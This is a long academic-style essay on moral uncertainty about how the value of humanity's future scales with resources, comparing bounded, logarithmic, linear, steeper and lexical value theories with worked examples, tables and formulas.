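Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore add bargaining. Each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the resources in proportion to credence. The representatives can make deals, and if they don't, each spends their own share. In the second case, let f, c and m be the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. The result is worth 10f − 10c + 3m under one theory and −10f + 10c + 3m under the other. Without a deal, both values are zero. Nash's solution maximises the product of the gains, which is 9 when all the money goes to the malaria charity. Multiplying either theory's values by a positive constant doesn't change the solution, so exaggerating a theory's values doesn't give it more influence.

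For the same reason, a theory also gains no influence when more really is at stake according to it, which is a drawback of not using an exchange rate between the theories.

Under bargaining, too, most of the universe could go to the linear theory's preferred use. Suppose the two theories favour different uses of resources and the linear theory has 1% credence. The bounded theory's representative starts with 99% of all resources but needs only about ten solar systems to get within 0.005% of the ceiling. They could trade nearly all the rest for the other representative's promise not to take serious risks of extinction. The linear theory's representative would then have almost the whole reachable universe to use, but could no longer gamble common-sense utopia to get it.

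## When the bounded theory's ceiling is uncertain or has no practical effect

A person who gives the linear theory no credence can still have a value function that rises almost in proportion to resources. The bounded theories considered so far had a known ceiling that applied to everything humanity does. If the ceiling's height is unknown, averaging over the possible heights may give a value function with no ceiling. A ceiling that applies to each person separately, or to the whole universe at once, may hardly restrict how much good humanity can do.

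### An uncertain levelling-off point

Suppose a person is sure that value stops rising at some amount of resources, s, but doesn't know what s is. With a hard cap, the value of x resources is min(x, s), the smaller of x and s. All versions of the theory then assign the same value to the first happy lives and differ only in when further lives stop adding value.

This resembles the apple example from Bentham's Bulldog, except that every possible cap is finite. If the cap is equally likely to be ten apples or ten million, the expected cap is about five million, and the smaller figure hardly affects it.

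The t-th solar system adds value only if the ceiling is higher than t, so its expected contribution is P(s > t), the probability that this is so. Adding up these contributions gives the average value:

V(x) = ∫ P(s > t) dt, from t = 0 to t = x

The linear theory is the case in which s is infinite, so with credence p in it, P(s > t) never drops below p. A finite s has the same effect on available choices if it is too high to reach. In a universe with 10^22 solar systems, 1% credence in a ceiling at 10^30 solar systems affects every available choice exactly as 1% credence in the linear theory would.

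How fast the average grows depends on how quickly credence in high ceilings falls off. Suppose s is at least 1, and P(s > t) = t^(−a) for any t above 1, where a is some positive number. (If a is 1, for example, there is a one in a thousand chance that the ceiling is above a thousand solar systems.) For x above 1, the integral comes to

V(x) = 1 + (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)

or to 1 + ln x if a is exactly 1. When a is below 1, V grows without limit, like x^(1−a). At a = 1 it still grows without limit, but only like a logarithm. When a is above 1, V can never exceed a/(a − 1).

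| a | Limit of V(x) | V(R) | Solar systems needed for a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 2 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^21 (25% of R) |
| 0.9 | None | 1,576 | 10^19 (0.1% of R) |
| 1 | None | 52 | 6 × 10^10 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 10.9 | 370 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the first three rows the average has no ceiling, although every version of the theory has one. This is possible because there are infinitely many versions, and only an average of finitely many bounded functions is always bounded. To keep the average bounded, the person's credence that the ceiling is above t has to fall faster than 1/t. Their credence must be less than one in a million that the ceiling is above a million solar systems, and less than one in 200 billion that it is above the size of the Milky Way.

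Since R is finite, though, what matters in practice is the highest ceiling the person takes seriously. Suppose they spread their credence evenly over the logarithm of s, from 1 to 10^22, so that each factor of ten gets 1/22 of it. The average is then

V(x) = x − (x ln x − x + 1)/ln R

which is about 2 × 10^20 at R. A future with a share f of all resources gets a fraction f(1 − ln f) of that, which reaches one half when f is about 0.19. So a mostly-great future needs about 19% of everything within reach. This person gives no credence to any unbounded theory, and thinks it as likely as not that the ceiling is below 10^11 solar systems, or half the Milky Way. But ceilings between 10^21 and 10^22, which have only 4.5% of the credence, supply 90% of V(R).

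Replacing min(x, s) with the smoother cap s(1 − e^(−x/s)) only raises the share from 19% to 20%. The top of the range matters much more. If the person spreads their credence only up to 10^15, a mostly-great future needs about 2 × 10^14 solar systems, a tiny part of R, but if they spread it up to 10^30, it needs 48% of R.

All these figures assume that the versions agree about small amounts. The person might think instead that the ceiling always has the same height, and that only the resources needed to reach it are uncertain. The value of x is then min(x, s)/s, and the same even spread from 1 to 10^22 gives

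V(x) = (ln x + 1 − x/R)/ln R

Value now grows logarithmically over most of the range, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about 4.5% of the maximum. A mostly-great future needs only about 4 × 10^10 stars, a fifth of the Milky Way. Common-sense utopia has 2% of the maximum value, and a civilisation that fills the Milky Way has 53%. A ceiling therefore doesn't have to divide futures into excellent and nearly worthless ones, and *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects bounded value as a reason to expect such a division.

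The choice of scale also determines whether MacAskill's gamble, a 10% chance of a civilisation twenty times the size of common-sense utopia, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If the versions of the bounded theory agree about small amounts, the gamble is worth 1.9 and the guarantee 1, because there is only a 6% chance that the ceiling is below twenty solar systems. If the ceiling has the same height in every version, the gamble is worth 0.008 and the guarantee 0.020.

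These distributions are only illustrations, and it is hard to see what evidence could favour one over another. The best reason to expect a low ceiling is that people believe in ceilings largely because common-sense utopia seems close to the best possible future. Forethought points out that a much higher ceiling wouldn't respect that intuition, so it has less support. That is a good reason to put most of one's credence on low ceilings, but it hardly justifies the confidence that the 1/t condition requires. Suppose someone has 99.9% credence in a ceiling at one solar system and gives the remaining 0.1% to the even spread up to 10^22. If the versions agree about small amounts, V(R) is still about 2 × 10^17, and a mostly-great future still needs 19% of R.

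### Ceilings that add up

A ceiling can also be low and precisely known without limiting total value, if it applies to each life and a civilisation can add more lives. According to Baker, some decision theorists argue that every rational individual's utility function should be bounded. If they are right, there may be a limit to how good one life can be. But the philosopher Bradley Monton, whom Baker cites, observes that one can always consider more orphans to benefit, and that their wellbeing matters just as much as that of those already counted.

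Suppose it takes one unit of resources to keep a person alive, and that y further units give that person a life worth 1 − e^(−y). No life can be worth more than 1. The most efficient choice is to spend about 1.15 further units on each person, for a life worth 0.68, and to use any remaining resources to create more people. Total value is then 0.32 for each unit of resources, however many units there are. Diminishing returns within a life affect how a civilisation should divide its resources, but twice the resources still support twice as many people. The total is bounded only if the number of people who count is fixed, as on a view that considers only those who already exist.

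Under average utilitarianism, by contrast, a limit on each life's wellbeing also limits the average, however many people exist. Without such a limit, average utilitarian value can still be approximately linear in resources, as MacAskill remarked in the symposium, because a civilisation could give everything to one individual whose wellbeing kept rising in proportion to resources. The result is the value total utilitarianism would give, divided by the number of individuals who have ever lived.

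That number may be large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates have lived in the past 500 million years. If all of them count, and each solar system gives the favoured individual one unit of wellbeing, using every solar system within reach raises the average by about 20. If only the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived count, the increase is about 10^11. The average grows linearly in both cases, but how much that growth matters in a mixture depends on how many individuals count.

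In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears criticise a view defended by Grill, on which a population's value is the sum of each generation's average wellbeing. If there is a limit to how good a life can be, making a generation larger can't raise its contribution beyond that limit, but each new generation adds more value. A civilisation that lasts five trillion years is then a thousand times as good as an equally happy one that ends with the Sun in five billion. So common-sense utopia has about a thousandth of the value of such a future, which is far more than one part in 10^22 but far less than half.

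Average utilitarianism faces the Egyptology objection that whether it is good to have a child shouldn't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. One reason to average each generation separately and add the results is to avoid this objection. Tarsney and colleagues reply that doing so avoids only the most literal form of the objection, because the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant to it.

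Larger units have the same effect. Suppose each galaxy has its own ceiling, and the example function 1 − e^(−z) gives the value of z flourishing solar systems in one galaxy. The most value a civilisation can achieve is then proportional to the number of galaxies it reaches, and common-sense utopia is worth about three hundred-billionths as much as the best future. But a mostly-great future needs only about 0.7 of a solar system's worth of flourishing in each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, or about 14 billion solar systems in all. A civilisation therefore has to spread very widely to achieve a mostly-great future, but it can leave nearly everything it reaches unused.

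If each civilisation has a ceiling, the total value depends on what counts as one civilisation. If humanity settled billions of galaxies, the expansion of space would eventually prevent most of the settlements from contacting one another. If they then count as separate civilisations, each has its own ceiling and the total is again proportional to their number. If they count as one because they all began on Earth, a single ceiling applies to all of them, but then the value of a distant settlement depends on where its ancestors came from, which seems odd.

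### A ceiling on the whole universe

A more natural bounded theory puts the ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. Forethought argues that such a theory is approximately linear in practice. If there are vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total value only slightly, and a small enough section of a curve is nearly straight.

Whether this works depends on the curve. Let B be the amount of flourishing elsewhere, measured in the same units as x, and suppose the value of a universe with total flourishing U is U/(1 + U). Humanity's contribution is then

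x / [(1 + B)(1 + B + x)]

If B is 0, a single solar system is enough to reach half the ceiling. If B equals R, humanity needs a third of everything within reach to get half of the most it could contribute. If B is a hundred times R, it needs 49.8%, almost the same as the 50% it needs on the linear theory. Humanity's contribution always levels off at about B.

By contrast, if the function is 1 − e^(−U), and humanity adds x flourishing solar systems to B elsewhere, humanity's contribution is e^(−B)(1 − e^(−x)). The background shrinks every possible human contribution by the same factor, so it does not affect which gambles are better. Common-sense utopia is still 63% as good as the best feasible future, even if there are a billion other civilisations. A curve is approximately straight only over changes much smaller than the scale on which it bends, which here is always one solar system. With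 a hard cap, humanity cannot add any value if other civilisations have already reached the cap.

The exponential version has a different problem in a mixture, where the linear theory can outweigh the bounded one from the start. Suppose p, the credence in the linear theory, is 1%, and the exchange rate doesn't depend on B. With five flourishing solar systems elsewhere, e^(−B) is about 0.007, and the difference between common-sense utopia and extinction is worth 0.004 on the bounded side and 0.01 on the linear side. The linear side is larger because other civilisations have already brought the universe past the marginal crossover at 4.6 solar systems.

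A theory that becomes linear may still count for very little in a mixture. If value is U/(1 + U) and B is a hundred times R, the best feasible future adds only about 10^−26 to the value of the universe. Someone who splits their credence equally between that theory and one that puts a low ceiling on the value of humanity's own achievements would still follow the second in nearly every choice, unless they put the theories on some other scale. But if value levels off only at about the scale of everything the universe already contains, humanity's contribution is nearly linear and large. For instance, if value is sU/(s + U) and s equals B, each additional solar system is still worth about a quarter as much as the first one in an empty universe.

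### Average and variable-value views

Tarsney and Thomas showed that average utilitarianism ranks options the same way as a critical-level view if the background population, which exists whatever we choose, is large enough. This critical-level view values a population by adding up how far each member's wellbeing is above or below the background average. It is additive because each person contributes independently of everyone else. How large the background population must be depends on the options.

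For two populations X and Y, write |X| for the number of people in X and C(X) for X's value on the critical-level view. If C(X) is greater than C(Y), average utilitarianism also ranks X higher whenever the background population is larger than

[|X| · C(Y) − |Y| · C(X)] / [C(X) − C(Y)]

For example, suppose that c is zero, X has 100 people at wellbeing 2, and Y has ten people at wellbeing 5. The critical-level values are 200 for X and 50 for Y. Without a background population, Y has the higher average, 5 against 2. The formula gives a tie at a background population of 3,000/150, or 20, where both options bring the overall average to 1.67. With a larger background population, X is better.

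Average utilitarianism and the critical-level view need a larger background population to agree about gambles than to agree that X is better than Y. Suppose the choice is between Y for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of X and a 70% chance that neither population exists. On the critical-level view the gamble is better, with an expected value of 60 against 50. With a background of 100 people, average utilitarianism already ranks X above Y, but it still ranks Y for certain above the gamble, because Y would raise the overall average by 0.45 and X by only 1. With a background of 10,000, X raises the average by 3.96 times as much as Y does, close to the critical-level ratio of 4, and the gamble is better. Tarsney and Thomas prove that these ratios also converge as the background grows. Agreement about gambles is what matters here, because a theory is linear or bounded according to how it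 ranks them.

Suppose that a common-sense utopia has 100 billion people at a time, each living for a century, and lasts five billion years, for a total of 5 × 10^18 people. Suppose also that the best feasible future has 10^22 times as many people, all equally happy and all better off than the background average. The gain in the average is again proportional to n/(n + Z), where n is the number of future people and Z is the background population.

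| Background population | Value of common-sense utopia, as a share of the best | Solar systems needed for a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (past mammals, weighted by brain size and lifespan) | Nearly 100% | Two millionths of one |
| 6.6 × 10^17 (past mammals) | 88% | 0.13 |
| 5 × 10^20 (past vertebrates) | 1% | 100 |
| 5 × 10^42 (100 times the best feasible future) | One part in 10^22 | 49.8% of R |

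The animals in Earth's past can make average utilitarianism roughly linear over a small number of solar systems. It is roughly linear over the reachable universe only if there are enormous populations elsewhere in the universe. Tarsney and Thomas call extraterrestrial civilisations an entirely speculative hypothesis, so only the first three rows use populations that there is good reason to believe in.

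The weighting in the first row comes from an objection they discuss, that a mouse might count as only a fraction of an individual. Counting each mouse as a fiftieth of an individual would still leave a background of about 10^16. Weighting by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to 10^13, which is far too small to have much effect on how average utilitarianism ranks futures the size of common-sense utopia or larger.

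Variable-value views converge on the same critical-level view. In their simplest form, value is average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population size that levels off. With a large enough background population, the function is so close to its limit that adding people affects value almost entirely by changing the average. Tarsney and Thomas can't say in general how large the background must be, because the function can stay close to linear up to any population size before it levels off. Up to that size, though, the theory resembles total utilitarianism, so its ceiling has little effect there either.

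To avoid all this, one could apply the average only to the part of the universe that present choices can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that different people would then consider different populations, and could frustrate each other's aims for no good reason. In their example, A acts first and chooses between adding a person at wellbeing 0, whose life will end before B acts, and a person at −1 who will live later. B then chooses between adding three people at 5 and one person at 6.

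- If A chooses the person at 0, B ignores that person, because their life is over, and adds the one at 6. A then gets an average of 3.
- If A chooses the person at −1, B has to include that person, and the three people at 5 give the better average, 3.5.

A therefore chooses the person at −1. But the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 would have been better for both, averaging 3.75 by A's count and 5 by B's.

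Some theories, such as geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, don't become additive in a large universe. This theory orders people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person before. As the background population grows, the weight of a better-off person becomes negligible next to that of a worse-off one, so even a tiny benefit to someone slightly worse off can outweigh an enormous benefit to someone better off. For example, if enough people already exist at wellbeing 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000.

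### Bounding only the difference humanity makes

The ceiling keeps its practical effect if it applies to the difference humanity makes and not to the total value in the universe. On this difference-making view, the value of what humanity does doesn't depend on how many other civilizations there are. Common-sense utopia can then be close to the best possible future in a universe of any size, if the ceiling is low enough. A person who is unsure how low it is still has to average over possible ceilings, and with the even spread from 1 to 10^22 may again need 19% of everything within reach.

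The main drawback of such a view is that it violates stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the violation with a fair coin in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022). The table gives the total goodness of the world, where y is any positive number.

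| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + y |

A gives equal chances that the world's goodness is 10 or 20, and B gives equal chances that it is 10 or more than 20. B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. But A makes a difference of 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B makes no difference on heads and a difference of 20 + y on tails.

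We can now apply a ceiling to the difference, for instance by making a difference of d worth 1 − e^(−d/10). A is then worth 0.63, while B is worth less than 0.5 however large y is, because half the time it makes no difference. So A is better even if B offers an even chance of a universe billions of times as good as anything A could bring about. With a function that has diminishing returns but no ceiling, such as the square root, B becomes better once y exceeds 20.

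A difference-making theory also isn't neutral between the people who accept it. Two distant civilisations could hold the same theory and know the same facts, yet disagree about which outcome is better, because each considers only its own contribution. Greaves and colleagues show that the results can be worse for everyone. In their example, two people can each save two lives for certain, but doing so causes a small harm. Each can instead take a gamble that saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. Both people want to be sure of making a difference, so they take the safe option, and together they save four lives but cause two small harms. If both had gambled, they would have saved four lives with no harm.

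The loss can be much greater at cosmic scale. Suppose a million independent civilisations can each choose either one flourishing solar system for certain or a 10% chance of 10,000, with extinction otherwise. If each civilisation applies the example function 1 − e^(−x) to its own contribution, it should choose the certain solar system, which has a value of 0.63, over the gamble, which has an expected value of 0.1. The universe then has a million flourishing solar systems. If all the civilisations had gambled, about 100,000 would almost certainly have succeeded, and the universe would have about a billion flourishing solar systems.

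Greaves and colleagues claim that someone whose preferences have this form isn't acting purely out of concern for how good the world is, though they don't conclude that it is wrong to care about the difference one makes. This objection is more serious for a bounded axiology than for a personal wish to have mattered, because an axiology is a theory of how good outcomes are.

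## Which growth rate wins: logarithmic, linear or faster

Value could level off as resources grow, increase ever more slowly without a ceiling, increase in proportion to resources, or increase faster than they do. If a person gives some credence to several such theories and keeps the exchange rates between them fixed, the mixture is a sum of terms w · f(x), where x is the amount of resources and each weight w is a credence multiplied by an exchange rate. As x goes to infinity, the fastest-growing term comes to dominate any finite sum, however small its weight. This is why the linear theory dominates bounded theories, and why a theory on which value grows like x^2 would dominate the linear theory.

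With finite resources R, a theory whose value grows quickly but has a small weight may never dominate the mixture. Which term is largest at R depends on the weights as well as the growth rates. The table compares six growth rates at R = 10^22, assuming that each civilisation puts its resources to their best use.

| Value of x solar systems | Value at R | Common-sense utopia, as a share of the best | Solar systems needed for half of the best |
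|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−x) | 1 | 63% | 0.7 |
| ln(1 + x) | 51 | 1.4% | 10^11 |
| √x | 10^11 | 10^−11 | 25% of R |
| x | 10^22 | 10^−22 | 50% of R |
| x^1.1 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^−25 | 53% of R |
| x^2 | 10^44 | 10^−44 | 71% of R |

### Slower than linear

Logarithmic value, which can also come from averaging over uncertain ceilings, has no upper limit, but half the Milky Way is enough for a mostly-great future. Efficiency matters little too. A civilisation that filled the reachable universe but got only a thousandth of the possible value from each solar system would still achieve 86% of the maximum. The logarithmic theory also matches MacAskill's view that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a 10% chance of something twenty times the size, giving them expected values of 0.69 and 0.30. The gamble would be better only if the larger outcome exceeded 1,023 solar systems.

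Forethought sets aside theories that are unbounded but slower than linear, because they have almost all the problems of bounded theories and are still fanatical, meaning that a tiny chance of a large enough prize can outweigh any sure thing. If value is logarithmic, this fanaticism matters little in practice. A one-in-a-million chance outweighs common-sense utopia only if the prize is about 2^1,000,000 solar systems, a number with about 300,000 digits. In a universe of 10^22 solar systems, even a chance of filling all of them would not outweigh common-sense utopia if it were below 1.4%. Fanaticism matters much more if value grows with the square root, because a 1 in 10^11 chance of filling that universe is then as good as common-sense utopia.

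A small credence in the linear theory dominates a logarithmic theory almost as easily as a bounded one. When k = 1, ln(1 + x) and x both have a slope of 1 at zero, so the two theories assign nearly the same value to the first happy lives. With 1% credence in the linear theory and 99% in the logarithmic one, the linear theory supplies most of the value of an additional solar system once there are about 98, and most of the total value once there are about 640. At R, weighted by these credences, the linear term is 10^20 and the logarithmic term is 50, so a mostly-great future again requires half of everything within reach. The linear term is larger at R for any credence above about 5 × 10^−21.

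A theory whose value grows only slightly slower than linearly is much harder to outweigh. If the 99% credence goes to x^0.9 instead, and the two theories agree about the value of one solar system, the x^0.9 term is about 6 × 10^19 at R. The linear term is then larger by less than a factor of two. If the linear theory had only 0.5% credence, its term would be the smaller one.

### Faster than linear

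A theory on which value grows faster than resources may sound strange, but there is a way to arrive at one. In the *Existential Choices Symposium*, Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, pointed out that holistic moral views can have this feature. If a whole arranged in a particular way is worth more than its parts, doubling the parts can more than double the value. For example, if what mattered were relationships between pairs of people, value could grow roughly like the square of the population. (The expansion of space would limit this, because people in galaxies that have lost contact can't form relationships, and value would again be proportional to the number of separate groups.)

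Let q be the credence in such a theory, and suppose that it agrees with the linear theory about the value of one solar system. With x^2, the steeper term is qx^2 and the linear term is px, so the steeper theory takes the lead at

x = p/q

If p is 1% and q is one in a million, that is only 10,000 solar systems. For the linear term to stay ahead at R, q would have to be below 10^−24.

With x^1.1, the lead changes at

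x = (p/q)^10

If the linear theory is a hundred times as likely as the steeper one, x^1.1, the steeper theory overtakes it at 10^20 solar systems, which is within reach. The crossover moves out of reach when the ratio exceeds about 158, and at a ratio of a thousand it is 10^30 solar systems. So although x^1.1 always wins in the limit, a fairly ordinary difference in credence is enough for the linear theory to outweigh it at every scale we can reach in our universe.

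This is a problem for the argument that linear value dominates. According to that argument, someone who believes that value is almost certainly bounded should still defer to the linear theory at large scales, because so much more is at stake if it is true. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts the linear theory should defer to x^2, because even more is at stake if value grows that fast, and then to x^3. If supporters of the linear theory find that absurd, supporters of bounded value can reasonably ask why they should defer to the linear theory.

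It gets worse if the list of theories has no end. Suppose a person gives credence 1/2 to x, 1/4 to x^2, 1/8 to x^3 and so on. The mixture is then

V(x) = x/2 + (x/2)^2 + (x/2)^3 + … = x/(2 − x)

for x below 2. From two solar systems upwards, the sum is infinite. Credences that fall fast enough do keep it finite: if the credence in x^n is proportional to 1/n!, the mixture is proportional to e^x − 1. But then value grows exponentially, even though it doesn't on any of the theories in the mixture.

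### The regress and the St Petersburg game

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a regress with the same structure. It considers views on which the best use of resources is ten, a thousand, a hundred thousand and then ten billion times as good as ordinary uses. The paper argues that, given how little anyone knows, it would be irrational to be a hundred times less confident in each view than in the one before.

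For example, suppose the credences are 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.09%, falling by a factor of ten each time, and that ordinary uses are worth 1 on every view. The four views contribute 9, 90, 900 and 9 million to the expected value of the best use. The sum does not converge, because each further view adds more than all the earlier ones combined.

The paper compares this to the St Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in an early form in 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the player wins 2^n dollars. There is a half chance of winning 2 dollars, a quarter chance of winning 4, an eighth chance of winning 8, and so on, so the expected winnings are

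½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is greater than any finite number. A player who maximised expected winnings would pay any price to play, despite a three-in-four chance of winning no more than 4 dollars.

Early solutions to this puzzle assumed that value grows more slowly than money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Cramér suggested in 1728 that money beyond some large sum adds no value, or that value grows like the square root of money. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithm in 1738. Each proposal makes the value of the original game finite. But as Menger later pointed out, the paradox returns under a square root or a logarithm if the prizes are raised until their value doubles with each flip. This means that only a ceiling on value rules out every version of the game.

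According to the encyclopedia entry, Hájek and Smithson call the paradox contagious, because any positive credence that the game is genuine gives infinite expected value to any option that includes the game. Credence in an endless series of moral views has the same effect. If two plans each have some chance of putting resources to the best use, both have infinite expected value, so the expected-value rule can't rank them, even if one has a 90% chance and the other a 1% chance.

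Physical limits on computation limit the value of the best use within each moral view, but not how large a ratio another moral view might assign to the same physical states, so they don't solve the problem.

### Can the regress be stopped?

One reply is that steeper theories violate separability. Tarsney and Thomas call an axiology additively separable if the value of a world is the sum of what the individuals in it contribute. Forethought applies the idea to resources at large scales and notes that only linear theories are separable in this sense. If one more solar system always adds the same amount of value, total value must be proportional to the number of solar systems. Under x^2, a civilisation with y solar systems gains 2y + 1 in value from one more, so the value of settling one place depends on how many distant places people have already settled.

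Separability gives someone who believes in the linear theory a good reason to reject x^2, but it is a much weaker reason for the person this argument is meant to persuade. Bounded theories also violate separability, so someone with 99% credence in bounded value is already 99% sure that separability is false. They can still say that common-sense utopia supports diminishing returns and that no comparable intuition supports increasing ones, but it is hard to see how this could justify a credence in x^2 below 10^−24.

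Forethought also calls steeper theories "ultra-fanatical", because they imply accepting a high probability of extinction for a chance to settle space just slightly faster. How high depends on how steep the theory is. Suppose faster settlement would bring 1% more resources. That gain would justify a 1% risk of extinction on the linear theory and a 2% risk on x^2. On a theory of the form x^a, it would justify a 50% risk only if a were about 70. If value grows like e^x, a civilisation should accept a 63% risk to gain one more solar system, however many it already had. The objection is therefore very strong against exponential theories and fairly mild against x^2. But x^2 still justifies high risks for larger gains. A civilisation with half the reachable universe should accept up to a 75% risk of extinction to get the rest, compared with 50% on the linear theory.

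The remaining reply is that these theories deserve very little credence, as Greaves and Ord say of "hysterical" theories. This works for x^1.1, because if p is 1%, any credence below about 0.006% is low enough. For e^x, the credence would need about 4 × 10^21 zeros after the decimal point, so in practice only a credence of exactly zero would do. With x^2, a person could insist on a credence below 10^−24, but a supporter of bounded value could equally insist on a credence below 10^−22 in the linear theory. The linear theory does have many defenders and a simple rationale, while x^2 has neither. That justifies a large difference in credence, but perhaps not one of twenty orders of magnitude.

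Unlike bounded and linear theories, x and x^2 have no overlap at small scales to support k = 1, so making them agree about one solar system is an arbitrary choice. If they agreed about the best use of everything reachable instead, the steeper term would never overtake the linear one as long as q was below p. But adding x to the steeper theory restores the overlap, because x + x^2 has a slope of 1 at zero and agrees with x about the first happy lives just as well as 1 − e^(−x) does.

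In a large universe, a victory for x^2 may be harmless. Suppose that the theory applies to the whole universe and that B flourishing solar systems exist elsewhere. Humanity's contribution is then

(B + x)^2 − B^2 = 2Bx + x^2

If B is a hundred times R, the second term is at most half a percent of the first. The theory is then practically linear, with a very large unit, and ranks nearly all gambles as the ordinary linear theory does. The same is true for any fixed power if B is large enough, but not for e^x, because a background of any size only multiplies humanity's contribution by a constant.

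None of these replies affects the regress in *Beyond Existential Risk*. A view on which the best use is a hundred thousand times as good as ordinary ones can be linear and separable, and can recommend no more gambling with solar systems than any other linear theory does. The regress would stop only if credences in such views fell by a larger factor than the ratios rose.

Another option is to change the rule for combining theories. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proves that maximising expected choiceworthiness is vulnerable to an extreme form of fanaticism, and examines an alternative that ranks options by a median evaluation. This rule ignores every other theory once one theory has more than half the credence. At 99% credence in a bounded theory, it would therefore ignore both the x^2 theory and the linear one.

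Sensitivity to risk is less drastic. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) discusses it, without endorsing it, as a response to problems with expected value that arise even if no outcome is infinitely valuable. It may not be enough here. Suppose we square the probability of doing at least as well as each view implies, as in the earlier example of Buchak's theory. If credences fall tenfold from one view to the next while ratios rise a hundredfold, every view still adds about 10 to the sum, so the sum diverges, as it does in the St Petersburg game.

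The replies work against theories that are only slightly steeper than linear, but they don't stop the regress. This doesn't support bounded value, because the steeper theories give even more weight to scale than the linear theory does. The regress is better evidence against the expected-value rule, or against fixed exchange rates, than for any particular growth rate. Someone who wants to keep both has to use judgement to stop at the linear theory, and should admit that stopping at bounded value takes the same kind of judgement.

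### Goods that outrank any amount of others

Lexical theories, which hold that some goods are better than any amount of certain others, seem to outweigh theories with any growth rate. For example, enough deeply fulfilling lives might be better than any number of lives barely worth living. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without making additional happy lives worth less.

The strictest versions fall outside the expected-value framework because they violate continuity. If any amount of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one, then even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a little of the higher good is better than a guaranteed universe full of the lower. No ordinary number can represent how much better the higher good is. What such a theory would do in a mixture depends entirely on the scale:

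- **The theories agree about the lower good.** The higher good then has infinite value, and the lexical theory decides every choice that affects it, at any positive credence and with any amount of resources. There is no crossover to reach.
- **The theories agree about the higher good.** The lower good then counts for nothing on the lexical theory. If the higher good grows in proportion to resources, the lexical theory is just another linear theory with a very narrow idea of what resources are for.

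The second scale seems more sensible, but it discards the lexical theory's claim that the lower good has some value. A person could also exclude strict lexical theories for violating continuity, though it would be odd to be certain they are false just because they don't fit the formula.

Lexical theories also face a well-known objection. Take a series of lives that starts with a wonderful one and ends with one barely worth living, each only slightly worse than the one before. Suppose that, at every step, any number of lives is worse than some larger number of the slightly worse lives that come next. Then any number of wonderful lives is worse than some number of lives barely worth living. Lexical theories deny this conclusion, so they must hold that at some point in the series, a slight loss of quality outweighs any gain in numbers. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to give these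 theories low credence, although low credence makes no difference on the first scale.

A milder version does satisfy continuity. It caps the total value of the lower good but not that of the higher good. A universe full of mild pleasures might then be worth no more than one solar system of the higher good. In a mixture with total utilitarianism, however, the mild pleasures would again count in proportion to their amount.

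### Several linear theories at once

If two theories are both linear, neither outgrows the other, and their weights matter at every scale. Sometimes they combine into a reasonable compromise. Greaves and Ord show this for critical-level views, on which a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some level. Consider a person with 40% credence in the total view, where the level is zero, and 10% in a view where the level is α. For n people with average wellbeing w, these two views contribute

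0.4 · wn + 0.1 · (w − α)n = 0.5 · (w − α/5)n

which is exactly what 50% credence in a single view with a critical level of α/5 would contribute. If α is 60, the combined level is 12, and a future of people at wellbeing 30 is good. If the person swaps the two credences, the level rises to 48. The same future is then bad, and it gets worse in proportion to its size. The linear term can therefore oppose expansion as strongly as it usually favours it.

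The combined view may also recommend a different use of resources. Suppose, as before, that it takes one unit of resources to keep a person alive and y further units to give them a life worth 1 − e^(−y). The best choice is to spend 1.15 further units on each person on the total view, and 2.1 on a view with a critical level of 0.5. With 40% credence in the total view and 10% in the critical-level view, the combined critical level is 0.1 and the best choice is 1.3 units. This choice achieves over 99% of the possible value on the total view and 81% on the critical-level view.

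Linear theories that disagree about what is good in itself are harder to combine. Forethought imagines a future full of "happiness machines", which are blissful but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If only conscious experience matters, this may be the best use of resources. If achievement, understanding and friendship matter, it may lose almost everything of value. Suppose a person has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and the best use of a solar system under each theory is worth 1 under that theory and 0 under the other, in the same units. Using everything for bliss then has an expected value of 0.6 per solar system, while splitting resources 60–40 gives only 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). Using everything for bliss is therefore best under the mixture, unless some hybrid use achieves more than 60% of the possible value on both theories.

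Adding bounded theories hardly changes this. For example, a person might divide their credence as follows:

| What matters | Bounded theory | Linear theory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 49.5% | 0.6% | 50.1% |
| Rich lives | 49.5% | 0.4% | 49.9% |

Moving a solar system from bliss to rich lives loses 0.002 on the linear theories and gains 0.495 · e^(−y) on the bounded one, where y is the number of solar systems already used for rich lives. The loss and gain are equal when y is about 5.5. So a person following the mixture uses five or six solar systems for rich lives and the other 10^22 for bliss, even though they think bliss and rich lives are almost equally likely to be what matters.

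This result depends on the exchange rate between the theories. If a solar system of rich lives were worth twice as much on its theory as a solar system of bliss is on the other, nearly everything would go to rich lives instead. If ordinary human lives have the same value on both theories, the advantage goes to the theory on which the best use of resources is worth more relative to those lives. This brings back the regress, because there can always be another theory on which the best use is worth even more.

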